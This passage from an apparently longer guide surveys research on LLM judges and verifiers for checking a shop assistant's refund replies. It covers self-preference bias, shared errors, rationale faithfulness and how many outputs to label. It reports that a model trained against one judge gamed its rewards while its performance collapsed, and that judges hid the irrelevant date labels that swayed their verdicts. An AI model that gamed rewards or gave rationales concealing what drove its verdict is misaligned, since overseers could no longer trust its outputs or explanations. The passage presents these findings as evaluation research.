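The formula cancels out only quality as the four judges rate it, and their ratings may be wrong. If only one judge detected a real merit in its own family's answers, the formula would count this as bias. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and adding their verdicts to a statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged (0.370 without them and 0.382 with them). The annotators agreed only moderately, so the verdicts may not account for all differences in quality.

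The average effect was 0.067, or 6.7 points of support. It was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The size is uncertain partly because the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8%, more than random choice would produce. These pairs count as ties, which hide any family preference the judge might have.

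### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge can prefer answers from its own family without identifying the author. It may favour text that it can easily predict, and models from one family tend to write alike. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens of each answer. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, or typical probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

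Adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The odds advantage of a same-family answer fell from about 35% to 12%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of the preference, since something else about the answers could make them both predictable and appealing to the judge. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

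A rewriting experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

### Gold judgments

The corrected measure needs judges from several families to assess the same answers. Chen and colleagues instead compare a judge's verdicts with "gold judgments" from three models outside the families they test. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answers, minus the share in which the gold judges prefer those answers.

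For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against Llama-3.1-70B's. It favored its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, while the gold judges favored them in 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's, which favored Qwen's answers in 50.0% of comparisons, would have suggested self-preference.

Gold judgments are more reliable as averages than as individual verdicts. The gold judges and people agreed on only 74 of 100 pairs, but most of their disagreements cancelled out, so the gold judges gave one model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%.

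A more serious problem is that a high DBG score can come from poor judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points. A model that deserves to win 8% of comparisons but judges them by tossing a coin would award itself 50%, for a DBG score of 42, without favoring its own outputs.

### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers that seem equally good. Two outside judges scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and Yang and colleagues paired answers whose average scores were at most 0.25 apart. They showed each model the pairs in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose one designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

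| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose another model's designated answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Self-preference can evidently be negative. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were near zero. But a result near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped, so its verdicts probably depended on the order rather than the content.

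The answers in each pair may be less equal in quality than their scores indicate. The two outside judges differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. If the judges consistently underrate one model's answers, that model will appear to favor its own answers even when it judges them accurately.

### The evaluator-quality baseline

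A judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate this weakness from self-preference in three steps:

1. Find comparisons in which the judge's own answer is wrong or inferior, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
2. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong or inferior answer from another model, and record the probability again.
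3. Subtract the second probability from the first. The remainder is the extra support that the judge gives its own bad answers.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU exam questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
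| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The first row supports the explanation that Qwen2.5-0.5B's high DBG score comes from random guessing. The model chose inferior answers about half of the time, whether they were its own or another model's. Some larger models, however, chose their own wrong answers clearly more often than they chose other models' wrong answers.

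Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, including one by Chen and colleagues. In their results, 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant, and 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Most of the self-preference those studies reported therefore looks like poor judging, but a real effect remains.

That remainder could include shared error, since a judge may favor its own wrong answer if it makes the same mistake when judging. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so shared error doesn't seem to explain the effect.

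### Evidence from current models

Most of these judges are old models, but a medical study found self-preference in current ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Like the corrected measure of Awuni and colleagues, the study compares how different judges ranked the same answer.

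On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers:

| Judge | Share of rival answers ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

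The win rates in the middle column are a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 has the highest, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below those of its rivals, but higher than the other judges did.

The values in the right-hand column are also limited, because a judge can't raise an answer much if others already rank it near the top. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus's bias could hardly have exceeded 1. The table therefore can't show that Opus is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol.

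Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, so by itself it doesn't establish family preference. The two averages together allow a rough calculation, however. If a judge ranks its own answer o places higher than the other families do, and its sibling's answer s places higher, then

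(o + s)/2 = 1.27 and o − s/7 = 1.22

The second equation contains s/7 because the sibling is one of the seven other judges. Solving the two equations gives o ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2, so judges seem to have favoured their sibling's answers nearly as much as their own. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known which judges were more accurate.

### A smaller effect on pass-or-fail verdicts

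A judge that ranks models has to choose between them, but the shop needs a verdict on one reply. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the shop's case. It tests whether models respond acceptably to prompts that involve a risk to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each graded responses from five models, including their own.

A regression on 7,489 verdicts found evidence of self-preference, though the raw failure rates showed no strong sign of it. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each generator failed, the odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge had generated the response itself. No judge evaluated another model from its own family, so the data don't show whether judges also favor related models. The ranking of the five models barely changed after the correction.

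An effect of this size would raise the shop's costs moderately. If the odds of a flag fell by 30%, the example verifier would flag about 62 defective replies instead of 70, and about 65 sound ones instead of 90. The total cost per 1,000 replies would rise from $1,080 to about $1,140 if a wrong promise costs $20, and from $1,980 to about $2,280 if it costs $50. The shop could avoid much of this increase by telling the judge to be stricter.

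### A study that found no family effect

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no preference among judges for their own model family when scoring health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They took each judge's scores for answers from its own family, then subtracted the human scores and the other judges' scores for the same answers. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, with p-values of at least 0.58.

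This result covers answers from only two model families. The judges' scores on these health answers also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human scores, so they may have been too noisy to reveal a preference. The study is a good reason not to assume that every judge is biased on every task, but it is weaker evidence than the positive results, which cover more families and show much larger effects.

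The size of the bias varies with the judge, the task and the form of the verdict, so a developer can't determine it for their own setup from a published average.

### Checking one's own work

The studies of preference test whether a judge treats authors equally, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the verifier improves the generator's answers. The paper covers 37 models and nine sets of problems with known solutions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

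Their measure assumes that the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54/66, or 82%, of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points over the generator alone. If the verifier shares many of the generator's errors and accepts 28 wrong answers instead of 12, the gain falls to 6 points.

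Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Verifier | Gain | False acceptances as the verifier gets better at solving the problems |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | Smallest | More |
| Another model from its family | In between | More |
| A model from another family | Largest | Slightly fewer |

A stronger model isn't necessarily better at verifying its own answers. One reason may be that some reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model then has fewer errors left to find, which is also a reason not to expect too much from confidence checks that use only the generating model.

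Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, even when the two models came from different families. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward familiar reasoning, but their study doesn't distinguish such a bias from shared mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The study also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so some of its cross-family pairs are closely related models.

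The gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it. A judge that learned the same false fact as the generator will miss the error unless it has access to a source that contradicts it.

### A test for preference and shared error

The shop can test a judge from its generator's family with about 4,000 cheap judge calls:

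1. Collect 1,000 customer questions. Get a reply to each from the shop's generator (A) and from a model in another family (B).
2. Choose two judges, one from A's family and one from a third family. If the second judge came from B's family, its own bias would distort the result.
3. Give both judges all 2,000 replies, with the policy, the customer's message and the same prompt, but without the author's name.
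4. Record the share of replies flagged in each of the four combinations.

Suppose the results are:

| | A's replies flagged | B's replies flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from A's family | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Judge from a third family | 17% | 19% | 2 points |

The outside judge also flags fewer of A's replies, so 2 of the 8 points may reflect the quality of those replies. The other 6 are extra leniency. This test needs two subtractions because pass-or-fail judges can differ in overall strictness. Awuni and colleagues needed only one because every judge in their design had the same total support to give.

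This costs $20 at half a cent per call and requires no labels. The margin of error is about 4.5 points if we treat the four shares as independent, and probably less, because both judges mark the same replies. With 100 questions it would be about 14 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The extra leniency could still be deserved, so a person who hasn't seen the verdicts should read the replies from A on which the two judges disagree. If most of the replies that only the outside judge flagged are sound, the outside judge is too strict with A's style.

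To tell preference from shared error, the shop can take defective replies that the judge from A's family passed and have another model reword them without changing any claims. If the judge now flags them, it was probably responding to the wording. If it still passes them, it either shares the mistake or can't detect it.

The shop can use the refund codes for a more direct check. It asks each candidate judge to answer the 200 labelled questions itself and counts how often the judge chooses the same wrong code as the assistant. If the assistant is wrong on 20 questions, a judge that repeats 4 of those errors is a better choice than one that repeats 12. The shop should also have a person read some replies that both judges passed, because comparing judges can't reveal an error they all share.

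### Hiding the author and changing the prompt

Hiding the author's name from judges is easy but does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. When they removed the scoring criteria, it was similar, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

A more structured prompt may reduce this bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average in the models with the largest biases. The method doesn't address errors the judge shares with the generating model, because a judge with a false belief will still rely on it when assessing accuracy.

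### A judge from another family

Using a judge from another model family is the simplest way to reduce self-preference. It also reduces some shared error, though it removes neither problem completely. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the scoring patterns of 14 judges on the health answers, the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. The only pair from one family ranked fourth. The company's name is therefore a useful first guide, but the refund-code test gives the shop better evidence.

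The shop can do this without sending data to a new supplier. Its current supplier may also host other companies' models, or the shop could pay to run an open model on its own server.

### Mixed panels

Taking the average or majority verdict of a panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one judge, as long as no model family dominates the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

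In a panel of judges, the weights matter as well as the membership. The *CAREBench* panel has judges from three companies, but Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight because this gave the best agreement with people. Claude's responses are therefore marked mainly by Claude. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues checked that the ranking held up with equal weights and without Opus, a sensible check for any panel with unequal weights.

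A panel of judges helps much less with errors that its members share. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 20% of replies. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10.4% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong about 13.1% of the time, and adding more judges with the same shared errors cannot bring that below 10%.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured this limit by having five judges from five companies score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows how closely the judges' scores, and those of a third human, correlated with the average of two human raters' scores. The correlations are the cosines of the published angles.

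| What the judges scored | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | Another human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptability of the language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Five judges were much better than one and provided nearly all the benefit of an unlimited number. But on the last two criteria, even the extrapolated unlimited panel did slightly worse than one additional human. Yet the judges agreed with one another about as well as the humans did, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

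Three judges would also cost the shop three times as much as one. A second judge from another family is likely to add more than a repeat call to the first, as Hu and colleagues found. A third judge is worth paying for only if it catches errors that the first two miss.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Exact matching, calculations and unit tests score an output the same way regardless of which model wrote it. They also avoid repeating the generator's errors, as long as the expected answer comes from another source. If a model writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

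The shop could write a short program that works out the correct refund code from the delivery date and the state of the box in the order record. It would catch an assistant that counts from the order date, even if every available judge made the same mistake. The free text would still need a judge, but given the correct code, the judge would only have to decide whether the text agrees with it, without interpreting the policy.

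## Verdicts that people can interpret and act on

When the verifier flags a reply, a staff member at the shop has to find the error and correct it. "Interpretable" is too vague a requirement to test, but it can be split into four questions:

1. Location: does the verdict point to the faulty sentence?
2. Evidence: does it show the policy sentence or order record that the reply conflicts with?
3. Reason: does it explain the conflict?
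4. Faithfulness: did the stated reason determine the verdict?

A person can answer the first three questions by reading the verdict alongside the reply and the policy. Answering the fourth requires an experiment, because a judge can write a convincing reason that had no influence on its verdict.

### Five verdicts on one wrong reply

Suppose five schemes check the reply that promises a full refund for the opened headphones, and the assistant has also entered the code "refund".

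| Verdict | What the staff member sees | Location | Evidence | Reason | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "2 out of 5" | No | No | No | No reason to test |
| Heatmap | Ten answers, six of them similar to each other and four similar to each other | No | Only the other answers | No | Yes, the score is the average of the cells |
| Judge's rationale | "The reply promises a full refund, but the box is open and the policy allows only store credit." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
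| Entailment report | "Full refund for opened headphones: contradicted by 'Opened items qualify for store credit only' (0.97)" | Yes | Yes | Only that the two conflict | Yes, the probability decides the verdict |
| Failed rule | "Code entered: refund. Code allowed for an opened box: credit." | Only the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the heatmap, the staff member still has to read the policy to learn which group of answers is right. The failed rule is the clearest of the five, though it doesn't cover the free text.

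A faithful verdict can still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that their entailment model, used on its own, gave a median support probability of 0.986 to claims containing a marked error and 0.995 to sound claims. A staff member who sees "supported, 0.98" therefore learns almost nothing from the number about whether the claim is sound.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges often reach the right verdict for a poor reason, and their rationales are easy to trust because, unlike the other verdicts in the table, they read like a colleague's explanation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models compared two sets of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the same set as the human experts. o3 matched three of the experts' four reasons, noticing that the other set broke the limit and left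 out the product's name. The smaller o3-mini matched none of them, and instead praised the emojis and the labels saying the ads were under 100 characters.

The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. A perfect match was sometimes impossible, because the experts listed up to seven reasons and the models had to give a short list, such as five. A judge can also have a good reason that the experts didn't write down, so a reason that doesn't match theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

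Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a reason that missed the main difference between two answers. These are their results on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human reviews:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of those with a wrong reason | Verdict and reason both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
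| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B, trained as a judge | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The judges are about equally accurate, but RRM-32B gives a wrong reason five times as often as GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons from the human reviews and also checked the judges' reasons against them, so its own figure of 5.6% isn't comparable.

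A judge's wrong reasons matter even when nobody reads them. Lai and colleagues used two of these judges to reward a model in training. The model kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but when RRM-32B was, the model's rewards rose while its performance collapsed, probably because it learned to produce the superficial features that the judge was rewarding. This is one comparison of two judges, so it is only suggestive.

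Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's share of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, while training that also rewarded good reasons lowered the share to 29.2%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a similar approach that needs no reference explanations.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between judges in a small test with planted errors. When judges chose the better answer on a difficult set, their rationales identified the real flaw between 44% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The confidence intervals are very wide, at 11 to 78% and 75 to 100%, so the ranking is uncertain. Developers should count verdict and reason together, because a judge can give good reasons for most of its correct verdicts and still be wrong most of the time. GPT-4o-mini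 gave a good reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but only about 20% of all its judgments had both a correct verdict and a good reason.

### Reasons that don't match the score

A judge's rationale is sometimes more accurate than its verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge identified the key error in a student's solution but still scored the solution too high. A program that reads only the score would miss the error that the judge had found.

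The format of the verdict affects how often this happens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had another model check whether each judge's critique supported its verdict. Critiques supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings. They also supported the verdict more often when the judge gave it before the critique, again in seven of eight settings.

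The closer match in the second result may only mean that the judge is good at justifying its verdicts, because a critique that the judge writes after its verdict can't have influenced that verdict.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

An experimenter has to change one thing and rerun the judge to find out what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with irrelevant labels, marking one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapping the dates. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither judge mentioned the dates in its reasons.

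There were exceptions on factual questions, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The six judges are old models, and each test used only 100 pairs. Still, GPT-4o's rationales showed no sign of its large bias.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests a possible remedy on five small open judges. The judge first writes notes that quote the text, then scores the answers using only those notes, which it can't edit. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of the same summary, labelled as the work of different kinds of author. When told that the labels were false, judges with an ordinary prompt reversed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time, compared with 5 to 22% for judges using the fixed notes. The notes also led judges to call most pairs a tie, which is correct for paraphrases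 but may explain part of this stability.

The paper also reports that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances correspond to cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62 under the paper's formula. Two explanations of the same comparison are very unlikely to be that dissimilar, so the reported size of the effect is doubtful.

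The shop can run its own version of these experiments on 50 flagged replies. If the judge's rationale cites "Opened items qualify for store credit only", the shop can change that sentence to allow a full refund and run the judge again. If the judge still flags the promise, it probably wasn't relying on that sentence. The shop can then restore the policy and change an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's name. The verdict should stay the same.

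### Requiring a citation for each complaint

A citation gives the staff member something to check, and it may also reduce wrong complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers written from supplied material. They numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. Wrong complaints fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

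This was a single run with one judge, and two things changed at once, so the numbering alone may have helped. The judge still made almost three wrong complaints per error-free answer. A citation shows where to look, but the cited sentence may not support the complaint.

For the shop, a sensible prompt would ask for the number of the policy sentence, then a pass or fail, then a one-sentence explanation. A program can confirm that the cited sentence exists and display it beside the reply.

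### When acting on a verdict makes the output worse

The shop could also send the verdict back to the assistant and ask it to correct its reply. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of loop with instructions that contain checkable constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, then revised each one once after receiving feedback. A program then counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revised responses met.

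| Feedback | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| List of constraint names from a judge that saw the instruction | 85% |
| A plain request to revise | 87% |
| Written report from a judge that saw the instruction | 88% |
| True list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The models could still see the instruction, so a plain request to revise gave them a second chance to follow it. They fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With reports from the judge that couldn't see the constraints, they fixed about as many (90) but broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else. In a separate run of three rounds, the share of constraints met fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

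In practice, a judge would usually see at least the customer's request. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request and hid only the constraints, its reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points on a subset of 300 responses, while simply asking for a revision raised it by 5.9 points. The harm also appeared with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

More specific verdicts were not always more useful. On the same subset, a bare score from 1 to 5 raised the share of constraints met by 3.6 points, less than the plain request did. Free text raised it by 5.9 points, but a list of constraint names, which looks easier to act on, raised it by only 1.3. The list wrongly flagged 61% of the constraints that the responses already met, compared with 52% for the free text. A fully correct list raised the share by 7.4 points.

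A detailed but wrong verdict can therefore do more harm than no verdict, because it directs the generator to change something that was correct. A plain request to revise can also do harm, and on arithmetic problems it was the worst option, lowering the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. The shop should test any automatic revision against both a plain request to revise and leaving the reply unchanged.

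### A test with the people who must act

People may ignore a bad verdict that a language model would follow, but they can also be misled. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is only 4 judgments out of 152. The justifications may have had no effect, and they didn't help much if they helped at all.

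The form of an explanation may matter more. In a user study from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants found the faulty step in 85.2% of attempts with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with plain reasoning text. The difference in how long they took was not statistically significant.

Like balanced accuracy, Zhu and colleagues' main measure gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to answers that readers judge well and badly without the justification. The shop can use a similar design:

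1. Collect 60 flagged replies: 20 with an error that the rationale explains correctly, 20 with an error that it explains wrongly, and 20 with no error.
2. Have ten staff members review all 60. Each person sees half of them with only a flag and the other half with the rationale as well, and the halves rotate so that five people see each reply in each form.
3. Ask them to mark the faulty sentence and correct it, or to approve the reply.
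4. Record the time, the share of errors found, and the share of sound replies that they changed.

Suppose the results are:

| Flagged reply | Handled correctly with a flag only | Handled correctly with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Error, correct rationale | 80% | 95% |
| Error, wrong rationale | 80% | 50% |
| No error | 90% | 70% |
| Average time | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |

The rationale saves time and helps people when it is right but misleads them when it is wrong, so the shop has to apply these rates to its real traffic to decide whether to show it. The example verifier flags 70 defective and 90 sound replies per 1,000. If its rationale is right for 60 of the 70 defective replies, staff would miss 8 errors with the rationale and 14 without it, but they would also spoil 27 sound replies instead of 9. At $20 per wrong promise, catching the 6 extra errors saves $120, so showing the rationale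 is worthwhile if spoiling a sound reply costs less than about $6.70. Counting the 53 minutes of staff time saved would raise that limit.

Developers need a different test, because the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model had caused a bad result. The shop could give its developers 20 verdicts, ask which part of the system they would change for each, and count how many of those changes correct the reply.

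## Comparing the remaining schemes and choosing one

Once a developer knows the conditions and has read the evidence on each criterion, the choice takes four steps:

1. Drop every scheme that fails a condition.
2. Drop every scheme that another one beats on every count that matters, such as detection, false rejections, price and speed.
3. Run the remaining schemes on the same labelled outputs.
4. For each scheme, add up the cost of running it, of reviewing its flags and of the defects it misses. Choose the lowest total.

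In step 1, the shop drops every scheme that needs a reference, labelled replies for training, or access to the generator's internals. It also drops every scheme that doesn't check the reply against the policy. This leaves an entailment model, a judge, and a rule that can check the refund code but not the free text.

Step 2 means the developer doesn't have to decide how much each quality matters. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. GPT-5.4 found more of the false citations than Mistral Large (77% against 72%), flagged fewer real ones (23% against 25%), cost slightly less and answered faster. A team choosing between the two could drop Mistral Large if the gaps are larger than the margin of error. However, a scheme that is worse on every measure can still be useful as a second check if it makes different mistakes.

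For step 3, testing every scheme on the same outputs helps a lot. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gave the same 495 claims to Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 187 times as much. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 0.733 and 0.738. But Jev's false acceptance rate was 23.2% (46 of the 198 unsupported claims), while Astra's was only 14.1% (28 of 198). The margin of error on this 9-point gap is about 4.5 points. If each model had received a different set of 198 unsupported claims, the margin would have been about 7.6 points.

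Running every scheme on every output also shows which errors the schemes share. Medical researchers often give a second test only to patients whose first test was positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) say in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that estimates from such studies are generally biased unless the analysis allows for this selective testing.

### How many outputs to label

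The precision of a measured false acceptance rate depends on the number of defective outputs in the test, not on the total. For a rate p and a margin m, at 95% confidence, a developer needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With p = 0.10 and m = 0.05, this gives about 138 defective outputs. The shop's 200 labelled replies contain only 20 defective ones, so the margin of error is 13 points.

If 5% of outputs are defective, a random sample has to contain about 2,760 outputs to include 138 defects, or about 13,800 if only 1% are defective. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a scanner for faulty benchmark tasks, where violations are usually rare. The developer therefore has to oversample defects by labelling more of the outputs that are likely to be defective.

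*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing outputs into groups and sampling the likeliest defects most heavily within each. Even a simple version reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 10% of a service's answers draw a complaint, and 30% of those are defective, compared with 2.2% of the rest. Labelling 660 answers with a complaint and 1,320 without estimates the overall defect rate about as precisely as labelling 2,760 answers chosen at random. The developer then has to weight the results by group. If the service gave 100,000 answers, each labelled answer with a complaint represents about 15 answers, and each labelled answer without one represents about 68.

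The signal that guides the sampling should come from outside the schemes under test, because a sample of only the items that an entailment model flagged would contain none of the defects that the model misses.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, show why the weights matter. Their verifier checked single claims about heart disease against medical guidelines. They asked a second model to recheck 300 claims that the verifier had accepted, and it disputed 11. A doctor then read all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the others without seeing any verdicts, and found 3 errors among the 11 and 2 among the 89. That is 5 errors in 100 claims, but disputed claims are much more common in this sample than in the 300. The weighted rate is

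(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

This is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that are accepted. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, it implies about 450 errors. The verifier correctly flagged another 284, so it may have accepted about 60% of all errors. Because the doctor found only five errors, that figure could range from about 25% to 77%.

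Sound outputs are easier to collect, but the false rejection rate needs a smaller margin of error because it applies to far more outputs. Measuring a 5% rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,825 sound outputs.

### A worked case

Suppose a large retailer's assistant writes 100,000 answers a day, of which 5,000 are defective. The retailer has tested an entailment model that costs $5 a day and a judge that costs $400. It could also combine them by sending the judge only the answers that the entailment model flags, and flagging only those that the judge flags too.

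If the two schemes make their errors independently, the combination catches 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of defects and wrongly flags 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of sound answers. The judge reads only 13,500 of the 100,000 answers, which costs $54 and brings the total to $59.

| Scheme | Defects caught | Sound answers flagged | Running cost | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 4,000 (80%) | 9,500 (10%) | $5 | 30% |
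| Judge | 4,500 (90%) | 4,750 (5%) | $400 | 49% |
| Entailment model, then judge | 3,600 (72%) | 475 (0.5%) | $59 | 88% |

The last column is calculated from the odds that an answer is defective. Before any check, these odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. A flag multiplies them by the ratio of the detection rate to the false rejection rate. This ratio is 8 for the entailment model and 18 for the judge, so the odds after a flag are 0.42 (a probability of 30%) for the entailment model and 0.95 (49%) for the judge. If both flag the answer, the odds are 0.053 × 8 × 18 = 7.6, a probability of 88%.

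The two-stage scheme has by far the most reliable flags, but it also misses the most defects. To weigh these against each other, suppose that reviewing a flag costs $1, that reviewers correct every defect they see, and that a missed defect costs m dollars. The daily totals are:

| Scheme | Total cost | If m = $3 | If m = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 5,000m | $15,000 | $50,000 |
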